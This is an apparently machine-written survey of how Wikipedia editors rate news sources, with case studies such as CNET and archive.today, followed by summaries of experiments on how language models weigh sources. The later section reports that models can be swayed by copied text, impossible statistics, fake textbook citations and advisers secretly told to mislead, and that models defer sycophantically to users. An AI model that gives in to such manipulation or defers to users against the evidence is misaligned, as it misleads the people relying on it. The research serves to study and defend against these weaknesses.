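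The list puts a "stale" symbol on an entry if nobody has discussed the source on the noticeboard for four calendar years, unless the source is rated unreliable because it is self-published or consists of users' contributions. Editors should still assume that a stale rating holds unless they have reason to think that circumstances have changed. As of July 2022, editors had last discussed the entertainment site *The A.V. Club* in 2014 and the political site Antiwar.com in 2011.

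In September 2024, an editor on the talk page for Wikipedia's perennial sources list proposed stricter rules for keeping a source on the list. A source would need at least three discussions within the previous five or ten years, each with at least five editors commenting on its reliability. The editor argued that opinions from 15 or 20 years ago are little help in judging a source today, and that the list had turned from an index of recurring disputes into a register of approved and unapproved sources.

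Others replied that a rating often stops people arguing about a source, so effective ratings would expire because they had ended the arguments. One editor said that many previously reliable sources had recently declined sharply and that the list needed to label them quickly, without waiting for a minimum number of discussions. Another suggested splitting the page into a general guide to sources and an index of past disputes. Within two days, the proposer dropped the stricter criteria and suggested asking only whether the list should change. The discussion had produced no agreed reform by the end of 2024.

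Both sides had a point, because a lack of discussion can mean that a newspaper is still excellent, or that it has got worse but has few readers to notice. The list records when editors last discussed a source, not when anyone last checked it. An AI system's operator could store both dates. A newspaper with no complaints since 2019 would then keep its weight if a check of 50 recent claims last month went well, and lose some of it if nobody had checked.

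By June 2025, editors had split the list into numbered subpages, which dealt with its length. The template showing the date of the latest discussion still marked old entries as stale. Editors have also continued to judge prominent new sources. For example, they deprecated Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia launched in October 2025.

Whether a source gets a rating depends largely on its prominence. D'Ignazi and colleagues found 376,566 different domains in the articles they collected, while the English list had about 1,200, or roughly 0.3% as many. Nearly half of the listed domains were on the spam blacklist. Still, over a fifth of English Wikipedia's articles cite at least one listed source. The list grows out of disputes among people who edit in English, so it mostly covers outlets that they read and argue over.

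The perennial sources list states that a source's absence from it implies nothing about the source's reliability. Editors may never have needed to discuss an excellent specialist journal, or may never have come across a bad website. An AI system should therefore treat an unlisted source's reliability as unknown and look for other evidence. If the owner of a chemical works buys a regional newspaper, Wikipedia's editors will probably not discuss the sale until someone objects to a citation of the paper.

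## Case reports of sources that were sold, captured, altered or cited in a circle

### CNET's three sales

The technology site CNET has changed owners three times since 2008, and the sales had different effects. The broadcaster CBS bought it in 2008, and Wikipedia's editors still rate its technology articles from the next twelve years as generally reliable. The marketing company Red Ventures bought it in October 2020, and the publisher Ziff Davis bought it in August 2024.

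CNET's standards fell under Red Ventures. According to Wikipedia's perennial sources list, executives pressed staff writers to treat advertisers more favourably in news stories and reviews. In November 2022, CNET began publishing articles written by an AI tool under the byline "CNET Money Staff". TechSpot's *CNET's AI-generated news experiment leads to Wikipedia downgrading its reliability rating* describes many errors and some verbatim copying in these articles. The tool wrote more than 70 finance articles, and CNET eventually corrected over half of them.

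The sale was public from the start, but most readers learned about the AI articles only in January 2023, when the news site Futurism reported on them. Editors lowered CNET's rating in February 2023. That was 28 months after the sale and three months after the first AI articles, but only about a month after Futurism's report, so most of the delay came while the problem was still hidden.

CNET's corrections were a poor guide to its standards because it corrected these articles only after outside pressure, whereas a newspaper that corrects itself usually has someone checking its work. In a Futurism passage quoted in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2024), a Wikipedia editor complained that CNET had followed its corrections with attacks on the journalists involved. A system that counts corrections should therefore also record who found the errors.

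Editors now have no consensus on whether CNET articles from October 2020 to October 2022 are reliable, and they rate later ones as generally unreliable. In 2021, that year's articles had a better rating than they do today. Red Ventures began deleting thousands of old CNET articles in 2023, so some of the site's best work may survive only in archives.

Red Ventures owned many other websites, and Wikipedia editors have since blacklisted two of them, The Points Guy and Healthline. One editor, Chess, argued that Wikipedia should judge the owner, because otherwise editors have to prove that each new purchase has gone bad while the company "can easily buy or start another". Tom's Hardware's *AI-generated content and other unfavorable practices have put longtime staple CNET* suggests that judging the owner might be warranted. But judging only by ownership would penalise Check Your Fact, a fact-checking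 site owned by the deprecated Daily Caller. Editors rate it generally reliable because it has an independent newsroom. An owner's record seems more useful for deciding which sites to check first than for setting their weights.

In June 2025, ten months after the sale to Ziff Davis, Wikipedia editors still rated CNET generally unreliable, although they acknowledged in their summary that the reasons might no longer apply. A system that checks only for decline will underrate sources that recover.

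### Fox News and gradual decline

Fox News's reliability rating on Wikipedia has fallen, although the Murdoch family has controlled the network throughout its history. In 2010, Wikipedia's editors considered it politically biased but generally reliable. In July 2020, a panel of three administrators found no consensus on its reliability for politics and science. As CNN (2020) reported, the panel advised caution when using it to verify contentious claims on those subjects.

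Editors discussed the Fox News website again from July to September 2022 (archived in Wikipedia's *Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 385*). The rating stayed in the middle category. Editors had failed to agree in 2020, but in 2022 they agreed that Fox was not generally reliable on politics and science. By June 2024, the rating for those subjects had fallen to generally unreliable.

In the 2022 discussion, editors argued about whether changes in a newsroom are evidence of unreliability. The editor who proposed the downgrade quoted press reports about new leadership at Fox's digital division. Fox had also laid off researchers and fact-checkers before the 2020 election, and more than a dozen digital reporters after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Another editor replied that such reports were irrelevant and that the question was whether Fox had repeatedly and deliberately published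 falsehoods. The proposer answered that the newsroom changes explained why quality had fallen.

The layoffs gave readers a reason to expect more errors, but only checks of the articles could show whether errors had increased. The first downgrade was in July 2020, so the layoffs cannot explain it if they came later. That downgrade rested partly on Fox's coverage of COVID-19 and climate change, and on its reports of "no-go zones" for non-Muslims in British cities. Fox had apologised for its no-go-zone claims in January 2015, five and a half years before the downgrade.

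Defenders of Fox argued that many of the errors were in headlines, which editors already treat as unreliable, and that every news organisation makes mistakes. Their opponents said volunteers should not have to "separate good Fox from bad Fox". An editor has to find a better source to confirm a doubtful Fox report, and can then cite that source instead. An AI system can search much faster than a volunteer, but it should usually cite the better source too.

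The 2020 decision left existing citations largely in place. WIRED's *Why Wikipedia Decided to Stop Calling Fox a 'Reliable' Source* noted that thousands of links to Fox News remained. Editors divided Fox's record by topic, which is easier than choosing a cutoff date for a gradual decline, but this leaves open how much to trust a Fox political report from 2005.

### archive.today and altered copies

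CNET's early articles could keep their rating because the new owner was not rewriting them, but archive.today, a site that saves copies of web pages, changed its own older material. English Wikipedia linked to the site almost 700,000 times, mostly so readers could check citations after the original page had disappeared.

*English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026) describes how users of the forum Hacker News reported suspicious code on archive.today's CAPTCHA page in January 2026. The code made visitors' browsers flood a small blog with requests to overload it. The blogger had written about the archive's anonymous operator in 2023, according to Ars Technica's *Archive.today CAPTCHA page executes DDoS; Wikipedia considers banning site* (2026).

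On February 7, Wikipedia's editors opened a request for comment on whether to remove or hide all the links and blacklist the site, discourage new links but keep the old ones, or do nothing. The main objection to a ban was that many pages were saved nowhere else. On February 18, editors learned that the operator had altered some saved pages, replacing one of the operator's aliases with the blogger's name. Two days later, the discussion closed with a decision to deprecate the site immediately. The closing statement, which longform.social reproduces, also called for removing every existing link and blacklisting the site as soon as practical.

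One editor later objected that there was only one known case of tampering and that its circumstances were unusual. This is a reasonable argument that most of the copies are probably genuine, because an operator with a grudge against one blogger has little reason to alter saved pages on unrelated subjects. But when the original page is gone, readers cannot tell which copies are genuine, and an archive is useful only if its copies match the originals. The stronger argument against removal is that it also discards genuine evidence. Some editors proposed copying the saved pages to Wikipedia's own platform, which would preserve access and prevent further changes but would not undo earlier tampering.

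Rating the archive by period would not have solved this, because its operator could alter a page saved in 2015 at any time, whereas a CNET article from 2015 is still the work of the old newsroom. An AI system can protect itself by storing a hash of each document when it first reads it. A hash is a short code calculated from the text, and changing even one letter will almost certainly change the code. If a later copy has a different hash, somebody has changed the document, though possibly for an innocent reason. A hash cannot detect changes made before the system first read the page, so the system would need a copy from a second archive to check for those.

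Editors had blacklisted archive.today before, in 2013, over link spamming and unauthorised bots that added links to it, but reversed that decision in 2016. Those offences showed that the operator would break rules, but not that the copies were false. After the 2026 decision, French Wikipedia also blacklisted the site. An administrator declined to block it on all of Wikipedia's sister projects because too many of them used it and English Wikipedia's decision alone was not enough reason to do so.

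### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

For decades, journalists and doctors had relied on the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a government health agency. On November 19, 2025, the CDC rewrote its web page on autism and vaccines. The Spokesman-Review reports that the page had previously begun with the statement that studies had shown "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism". In the new version, the CDC denied that there was evidence for saying that vaccines do not cause autism, arguing that studies had "not ruled out the possibility" of a link with infant vaccines.

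The agency kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" but added an asterisk. In a note, it said it had kept the heading because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, the chair of the Senate health committee. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, had made commitments to Cassidy to win confirmation.

A health department spokesman told Axios that the update to the CDC's website reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science", but did not answer questions about who was involved (*CDC changes website to promote debunked vaccines-autism link*, 2025). Five agency officials said that the CDC's own experts on vaccine safety and autism had not known about the change in advance, according to a Washington Post article that HIFA, a health information forum, reposted. A source that bypasses its own experts no longer has what made it reliable.

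The new wording is harder to score than an ordinary false claim. No set of studies can rule out every possible effect, so someone could write a similar sentence about vaccines and almost any illness. The sentence misleads by leaving out how much evidence there is. In Michigan Public's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025), the president of the American Academy of Pediatrics said that more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people, had found no link. A checker who marks isolated sentences true or false could miss this distortion, so a better test is whether someone who read only the page would form a false belief.

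Medical bodies responded within a day. AAFP's *Statement from Leading Medical, Health and Patient Advocacy Groups* (2025), dated November 20, called the idea that vaccines cause autism outdated and disproven. Doctors interviewed for CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy* said people could no longer trust the CDC. The rating website Media Bias Fact Check's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC)* now classifies the agency as a questionable source.

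By March 2026, Wikipedia's article *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention* described warnings from public health experts about the agency's scientific independence, and efforts by states and medical societies to build a "shadow CDC". The article does not include guidance on whether editors may still cite the agency on vaccines.

In October, before the page changed, the Association of Health Care Journalists (2025) warned its members that they could no longer trust the CDC on vaccines. It dated the first major public sign of the problem to May, when Kennedy announced that the agency would stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. Some senior officials resigned in August. i-Base, a British source of HIV treatment information, reports that 20% of the agency's employees were dismissed.

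The damage was uneven. Patient Care (2025) pointed out that another CDC page still said that studies continued to show "no relationship between vaccines and autism". In *Why CDC health data are still reliable*, reprinted by White Plains CNR, an epidemiologist expressed continued confidence in the agency's data despite interference with its communications. A system that gave all government sources the same weight would treat both vaccine pages alike, but one that compared them would notice the contradiction and look for other evidence. The CDC's older text, such as the December 30, 2024 version of *Autism and Vaccines* (2024), still agrees with the research, so a newer page is not always better.

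An automatic alert for changed web pages would have caught the rewrite the same day, but it would also have raised a false alarm in January 2021, when the heading about vaccines and autism disappeared from the same page. An anti-vaccine group announced that the CDC had given in to its legal demands. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, found that the body of the page still denied any link and that the heading had probably disappeared during reformatting. A system should therefore compare the claims in the two versions, because the text can change while the claims stay the same.

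### A dead website under its old name

The Unofficial Apple Weblog, or TUAW, was a popular site about Apple products until its owner, AOL, closed it in 2015. In 2024, a company called Web Orange Limited bought the name and web address, but not the original articles. It filled the site with AI-written text, including rewrites of old posts, under the names of former staff. The first prominent public sign came in July 2024, when a former writer, Christina Warren, found her name on articles she had not written. The Verge reported her complaint that month.

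A system that identifies a source by its web domain would give the new TUAW the old site's record. Gradually discounting old evidence might not prevent this, because a system that does so only when it makes a new check would have discounted nothing during the nine years the site was closed. The system's operator should end a source's record when the source closes, and treat any later site at the same address as a new source. A change in the domain's registration, or several years without new articles, would be enough reason to do this.

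The original TUAW articles are as reliable as before, but their old links may now lead to AI-written versions. An independent archive is the best evidence of what the writers published, as long as its operator has not altered the copies.

### Citations that go in a circle

In February 2009, a false name passed from Wikipedia to the German press and back within days. An anonymous user added an eleventh given name, "Wilhelm", to the German Wikipedia article about Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, who was about to become Germany's economics minister. The tabloid *Bild* printed the longer name on its front page, and the website of the news magazine *Der Spiegel* used it too. When Wikipedia's editors questioned the addition, someone cited the *Spiegel* report as evidence. The anonymous user then explained the hoax on BILDblog, a site that monitors the German press.

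An American case lasted much longer. In *How a Raccoon Became an Aardvark* (*The New Yorker*, 2014), Eric Randall traces it to July 2008, when a student named Dylan Breves edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a South American relative of the raccoon. The edit said that people also called the animal the "Brazilian aardvark". Breves had made the name up as a joke and gave no source. British newspapers and a university press book later used the name, and the Wikipedia article eventually cited a 2010 report in *The Telegraph* to support it. The joke was public by May 2014, almost six years after the edit.

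Newspapers could not change Guttenberg's name by printing a false one, but if enough people call the coati a Brazilian aardvark, that becomes a name people use for it. Later reports are then evidence of how people use the name, though not of where it came from.

Wikipedia keeps a dated copy of every version of an article, which makes these circles easier to find. A system can look up the first version that contained a claim and check whether the claim had a citation. If it had none, and every source now cited for it appeared later, those sources may have taken the claim from Wikipedia. The system should then give them little weight as confirmation unless they show where they got the information. For the coati, this test would have flagged the 2010 citation as soon as an editor added it.

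An earlier source makes circular citation less likely, but it does not prove the claim. In March 2022, editors suspected that Wikipedia had helped to spread an unsupported claim about the history of science. The thread in Wikipedia's *Archive 370* mentions a 1983 book that made the same claim before Wikipedia existed. However, the excerpts that one editor could see gave no evidence, and later reliable sources contradicted the claim. Wikipedia may have repeated an old error rather than introduced it.

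### What came before the errors

The table compares the five sources. For the CDC, it lists the first collective response from medical bodies, which was not a rating.

| Source | What changed | First public sign | Formal response | Delay | Older material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNET | Sale in October 2020, AI articles from November 2022 | The sale, then press reports in January 2023 | Downgrade in February 2023 | 28 months after the sale, 3 after the AI articles | Still generally reliable up to the sale |
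| Fox News | Gradual decline | Apology in January 2015 | Downgrades in July 2020 and by June 2024 | 66 months from the apology to the first downgrade | Thousands of links stayed |
| archive.today | Attack on a blog in January 2026, altered pages | Forum reports in January 2026 | Deprecation on February 20, 2026 | About a month after the reports, 2 days after evidence of tampering | Editors decided to remove all links |
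| CDC vaccine page | Rewrite on November 19, 2025 | Vaccine policy change in May 2025 | Joint statement on November 20, 2025 | 1 day after the rewrite | Earlier text still agrees with research |
| TUAW | Revival with AI text in 2024 | Former writer's complaint in July 2024 | No known rating | Not measurable | AI rewrites at the old address |

CNET and TUAW came under new control before they became less reliable. At the CDC, a new health secretary took office and staff cuts were made before the page was rewritten. Staff cuts also came before the later downgrades of Fox News. At archive.today, the first sign was the operator's attack on a blog. Editors argued in early February that an operator willing to do this might not be trustworthy, and they turned out to be right about the saved pages.

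Sources often show the same signs without declining as badly. CNET kept its good rating from Wikipedia's editors after CBS bought it in 2008, as did *The Washington Post* after Jeff Bezos bought it in 2013. After BuzzFeed News laid off staff in January 2019, some editors advised more caution with its later articles, but it was still rated generally reliable when it closed in 2023. A system that sharply cut a source's weight after every sale or layoff would have lost useful reporting from all three.

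A decline in reliability can be easy to miss when it affects only part of a source. In Wikipedia's *Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 430*, an editor reported that *USA Today*, which had a good rating, was publishing "contributor" posts that were essentially advertisements and had no editorial oversight. A system could use bylines or sections to separate these posts from staff reporting, without waiting for the newspaper's average reliability to fall.

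These cases also cannot show how well any sign predicts decline, because they were chosen for going wrong. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 newspapers are sold, and that 10 of those 100 become unreliable, compared with 18 of the 900 that are not sold. Someone who studied only the 28 failures would find that 36% had been sold. They would not learn that 90% of the sold newspapers stayed reliable, or that sold newspapers were five times as likely to become unreliable (10% compared with 2%). An operator needs both of those facts to decide how to respond to a sale.

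Famous cases also make raters look quicker than they usually are. More than 200 editors took part in the archive.today discussion, but a regional newspaper may decline for years without anyone discussing it. After a failure, people can nearly always find something that seems like a warning. The epidemiologist who wrote about the CDC avoided this problem by describing four worrying scenarios in February 2025 and later reporting that two had occurred.

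Researchers could measure how well early signs predict a change in reliability by choosing newspapers before knowing what happens to them. They would take every newspaper sold in a given year, match each with a similar one that was not sold, and check a random sample of the claims each newspaper in the pair published before the sale and for several years afterwards. They could use the same design to study layoffs and changes of editor, and they would also count the newspapers that improved.

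## Experiments on how much weight language models give a source

Language models give some sources more weight than others even when no operator has rated them. To measure this, researchers keep a claim the same, change its source, and record how the model's answers change.

A model can misjudge how reliable a source is, or it can judge correctly and then not use that judgment. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), a study of how models weigh spiritual and scientific claims, credits this distinction to Ashkinaze and colleagues, whose Learn2Discern test pairs altered answers with real news outlets of known reliability. Giving a model better reliability ratings would fix only the first problem.

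### Preferences between types of source

Schuster and colleagues invented both the claims and the sources, so that models could not rely on what they had learned about real ones. In each test, a model saw two tables describing the same fictional person, building or event. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions. It answered once without sources and once with a source named above each table. The measure is the difference:

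source preference = probability of answer A with sources − probability of answer A without sources

Suppose a model gives the first table's date a probability of 50%. If that probability rises to 62% when the first table comes from a government agency and the second from a newspaper, the model's preference for the agency is 12 percentage points. The researchers averaged this preference over 7,440 conflicts, and showed each conflict in both orders because models often favour an option based on its position.

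Across the 13 models, government agencies ranked first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media accounts last. Eleven models preferred both agencies and newspapers to either individuals or social media accounts. Every model also preferred a table with a named source to one without. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models still usually chose one of the tables, although they had no good way to tell which was right.

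This ranking is a reasonable default for someone's date of birth. But the models were told only what type of source each one was, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would abandon the default for a government agency with a bad record. All 13 were open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, and they answered without reasoning first, so current models may behave differently.

### Repetition and independence

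The models' preference for government sources reversed when a weaker source's claim appeared twice. Schuster and colleagues showed models one table from a government agency and two identical tables from a single social media account. All 13 models favoured the account, and their preferences shifted by about 30 points on average. The shift was similar, about 34 points, when two different accounts each supplied a table. But when a single table carried both accounts' names, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still favoured the government.

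The extra copy of the text influenced the models much more than the extra source did, although only the extra source could have added evidence. This makes the models easy to manipulate, because copying text takes little effort.

Instructing models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Training worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, to give the same answers when a table appeared twice as the original gave when it appeared once. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this cut the effect of repeating an unattributed claim by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for government over unattributed claims. The method also worked on types of source that were not in the training data. However, the researchers tested it only on this model and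 with exact copies, whereas websites often reword what they take from each other.

Newer models can distinguish copies from independent reports, at least when the text explains where each report came from. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios with conflicting reports. In one comparison, two messengers passed on either the same original record or two separate ones. Separate records changed GPT-5.4's choices by 75 percentage points, Qwen3.5-27B's by 59 and GPT-6 Sol's by 42. Repeating one report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by only 2 points.

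These results depend on how the evidence is arranged. In another set of scenarios, which also varied the sources' track records and the quality of the evidence, the sources' independence changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by less than 1 point. Web pages also seldom state their origins as clearly as these scenarios did, so a retrieval system would have to work out those origins before the model could use them.

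### What models say and what they do

Asking a model which sources it trusts is the simplest way to find out, but its answers don't always match its choices. Schuster and colleagues asked 13 models about 15 pairs of source types and compared the answers with the models' choices between conflicting tables. In 139 of the 195 comparisons, the stated preference was in the same direction as the choices but stronger. In 38 (19%), it was in the opposite direction. For example, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B favored younger people's claims over older people's when the two conflicted, but rated older people as more credible when asked.

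The models also differed less in their stated preferences than in their behaviour. This may be because a direct question draws out common opinions about credibility, which have less influence when a model is answering other questions. An operator who wants to know how a model weights sources should test it on conflicting documents rather than rely on its stated preferences.

*Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) reports a smaller gap. Models rated an answer about 0.10 points higher on a seven-point reliability scale when the prompt attributed it to them rather than to another assistant. But they corrected wrong answers every time under either attribution, so a difference in ratings need not change what a model does.

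The gap can also be very large. In another part of their study, Zhang and colleagues gave models two contradictory sources. One had been correct in seven of its eight earlier reports, and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked the models which source had the better record and, separately, which claim the evidence supported. They then swapped the two records and measured how far the models' choices followed the better one.

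| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping the records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

Under the beta model, records of 7 out of 8 and 4 out of 8 give reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. If there are only two possible answers and nothing else separates them, the better source's claim is four times as likely to be true as the other's. A reader who has to choose should therefore pick it every time, which would give an effect of 100 points. GPT-6 Sol met this standard, while Qwen3.8-27B almost always identified the difference between the sources but made no use of it.

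A forced choice can't show how much weight a model gives a record, though. A model that put the odds at 4 to 1 and one that put them at 400 to 1 would make the same choices here, but the second would be far too confident.

The researchers also tried to make three Qwen models use the records. Restating the relevant facts at the end of the prompt raised the effect of swapping records from 1 point to 26 in one 27-billion-parameter model and from 5 to 14 in another. When they organised these facts by source and added a general rule for weighing evidence, the effect rose to about 65 points in both. The smallest model, with 9 billion parameters, hardly changed. This suggests that operators could easily improve a retrieval system by putting each source's record beside its report and telling the model how to use it. The evidence comes from invented scenarios and one family of models, so an operator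 should test this change on real documents first.

### When a prompt states a source's accuracy

If a prompt states how often a source is right, researchers can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much weight the source's claim deserves and compare that with the weight models give it. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with four-option multiple-choice questions in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*

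Suppose a predictor is right with probability r, and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. If option X is correct, the predictor names it with probability r. If X is wrong, the predictor names it with probability (1 − r)/3. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, 3r/(1 − r). The researchers worked with the natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, which turns multiplying by a likelihood ratio into adding its logarithm:

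change in log-odds = log(3r/(1 − r))

A predictor with 25% accuracy does no better than guessing, so the formula gives 0. Below 25%, the result is negative, because the predictor's choice of an option is evidence against that option. Raising the accuracy from 5% to 95% should raise the change in log-odds by 5.89.

The table compares the formula with the average change in two small models, each tested on 200 questions.

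| Stated accuracy | Bayes' rule | Qwen 3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 1.61 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.68 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.91 |

As the source's accuracy rose from 5% to 95%, the change in log-odds rose by only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Qwen gave about the right weight to a source that was 95% accurate, but far too much to a poor one. Gemma gave nearly the same weight to every source, which was too much for poor sources and too little for good ones.

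Comparing the last rows shows how the models treat a declining source. If a source's accuracy falls from 95% to 50%, its claim should multiply the odds by 3 instead of 57. The multiplier fell from about 54 to 18 in Qwen and from about 7 to 5 in Gemma. Even an operator who noticed the decline and told these models about it would have corrected only part of the error.

The researchers also tested hints without numbers, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)", from a professor, a friend and a dog. They used 800 questions per model. The professor had the most influence, with an average change of 3.86 in Qwen and 3.42 in Gemma. But the dog, at 2.40 and 2.08, had about as much influence as the friend. In one answer, Qwen wrote, "I must trust the Dog's intuition." Even a hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" moved both models slightly towards the suggested answer. When the professor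 said that the answer was not X, however, both models moved away from X. So the models could treat a hint as evidence against an option if the wording was explicit, but they did not infer this from a source's low accuracy or bad intentions.

A possible cause is training that rewards models for agreeing with users. A very small model, trained from scratch and rewarded for following hints, came to be influenced even by a source that carried no information. Such training can therefore produce the effect, but this experiment doesn't show that it did so in Qwen and Gemma.

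The main limitation of this study is that the models were small, with about 2 to 4 billion parameters, because sampling each question up to 500 times took too much compute with larger ones. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested four much stronger models: Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna). They took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim from a source that a wrong answer was correct. The prompt described the source as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The models followed the source more often as its stated accuracy rose.

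This is consistent with the results for small models, which also moved in the right direction between 5% and 95%. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models switched answers but did not compare this with Bayes' rule, so their result does not show whether strong models adjust by the right amount.

The same paper also found that models that defer more to users tend to be more open to good sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a credible source, such as a textbook, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions in this test were correct, so some of those Opus 5 rejected were useful corrections. Prompts that warned models only about deferring to users also made them follow credible sources less. An operator who makes a model less deferential to users may therefore make it less likely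 to accept a reliable newspaper's correction.

The right response to a source also depends on what the model already knows. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) reports that, in all nine models tested, a source of the same reliability could improve accuracy on questions the model found hard and reduce it on questions the model usually got right. An informative source would not, on average, make a reader who applied Bayes' rule correctly less accurate, so these drops suggest that models give sources too much weight on subjects the models know well. But ignoring sources would be worse. For a source that was 80% accurate, always consulting it lowered accuracy by at most 9.5 percentage points compared with the best policy, while never consulting it lowered accuracy by 18 to 35 points.

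### Impossible statistics in a professional style

A source can also gain influence through the way it presents a claim. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace chat in which four sources gave different estimates of the same quantity. One source described a plausible method and added statistics, which were sometimes impossible. For example, an analyst estimated that a company kept 49% of its customers, with a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points, when it should have been about 2 points for the sample of 2,400 customers.

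When the researchers showed a model only the analyst's claim and asked for a statistical review, it identified this flaw at least 95% of the time. Impossible figures in the marketing and public health scenarios were harder to spot, and every model usually missed the one in marketing.

In the chat, adding valid statistics to a description of the method moved the models' estimates towards the source, and adding impossible statistics had about 74% of that effect. The models' written reasoning contained doubts about the customer figures in only 12% to 29% of cases, and even then it often endorsed the source. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the margin "suspiciously tight" but still gave the analyst's estimate significant weight.

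The researchers tried a checklist that named the exact errors to look for. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the source and 1 means adopting its estimate, the checklist lowered Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on the source by 0.39 when the statistics were impossible, but also by 0.18 when they were valid. Pradhan and Goley call the effect of such prompts blanket scepticism. That seems slightly too harsh, because in their results the checklist also widened the gap in reliance between valid and impossible statistics for all six models. However, writing such a checklist requires knowing the errors in advance.

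A captured statistics office could exploit this weakness by keeping its templates, technical vocabulary and decimal places while it changes the inflation figures. A safer design would have the model check each document's figures before it sees the other documents, then pass the results to the step that combines them. The experiment suggests this would catch obvious errors, but not the ones that models miss even when they check a claim on its own.

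### Pressure and bad advice

A model also has to tell a correction from an attempt to mislead it, which is the task that Sperber and colleagues call epistemic vigilance. How often a model gives in to a user does not measure this, because a model that never gives in can't be corrected. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, therefore challenged seven models both when they were right and when they were wrong. They scored how well each model told the two situations apart with a measure called d′:

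d′ = z(share of correct challenges accepted) − z(share of wrong challenges accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A model that accepts 80% of correct challenges and 20% of wrong ones scores about 1.7, and one that accepts both equally often scores 0.

Two GPT-6 models scored between 1.5 and 1.8 and accepted at most 25% of wrong challenges. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small Ministral models scored below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B accepted nearly every challenge, right or wrong, so its score means little.

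Five of the seven models gave in more readily when the user's challenge named a textbook they could not consult, and four of them became worse at telling good challenges from bad ones. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognised the real books could have used this to do better. Systems that treat a citation as support without opening it may make similar mistakes.

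Instructing models to change their answers only for good reasons mostly made them less likely to change their answers at all. When a user claimed authority, the instruction cut Llama's acceptance of wrong challenges from 97% to 11%, but it also cut acceptance of correct ones from 99% to 38%.

Whether a model gave in during an argument did not predict whether it gave in when it had to act. In a second test, the models worked as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account's email address only for verified users. Five of the seven, including Llama, never broke this rule. A clear rule tied to a check the model can see may be easier to follow than a general instruction to be careful.

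*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) studied advice during longer tasks. Six frontier models had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, choose the best deal among online listings that included a scam, or pick the code change that fixed a security flaw. Another model, GPT-5, advised them under secret instructions either to help or to mislead. Without advice, the models succeeded in about 67% to 74% of tasks. Misleading advice cut their success rate by 40.6 percentage points on average, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. The study used only 24 different tasks, so the figures for individual models are uncertain.

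The models could often recognise bad advice when asked. On a scale from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal), they gave actions recommended by misleading advisers an average rating of −0.47 and actions recommended by helpful advisers 0.54. As with the impossible statistics, they did not use this ability while doing the task.

The researchers built a program around the model to make it use this ability. In separate queries, the program asks the model to identify the action the adviser recommends, to estimate that action's value without seeing the adviser's arguments, and to choose an action without any advice. The program then updates a trust score for the adviser, which starts at 0.5, and follows the advice only if the score exceeds an estimate of the model's own success rate. The program raised success by 36.4 points when the advice was misleading, compared with 18.1 for a simple warning in the prompt,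 but lowered success by 17.2 points when the advice was helpful.

The program's formulas may explain why it wastes good advice. If a model succeeds 70% of the time on its own, the program follows the adviser's first suggestion over the model's own choice only if that suggestion receives a value above 0.89. Like other methods that judge sources by plausibility, the program also lowers its trust in a good adviser whenever the model misjudges the advice.

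### Why a stated accuracy is not a track record

These experiments measure how much weight a model gives a source at one moment. When a prompt gives a source's accuracy as 75%, somebody has already chosen which claims to check, checked them, and decided how far back to count. A system that tracks sources has to do this itself. A single percentage also leaves out the order of the results, so it doesn't show whether the source's accuracy has changed.

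Suppose that two newspapers were each right on 12 of 16 checked claims, but the first made its four errors at the start and the second made them at the end. Both have a stated accuracy of 75%, so a language model that responded perfectly to that figure would give them equal weight. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, however, the beta model gives the first newspaper a score of 0.81 and the second 0.56.

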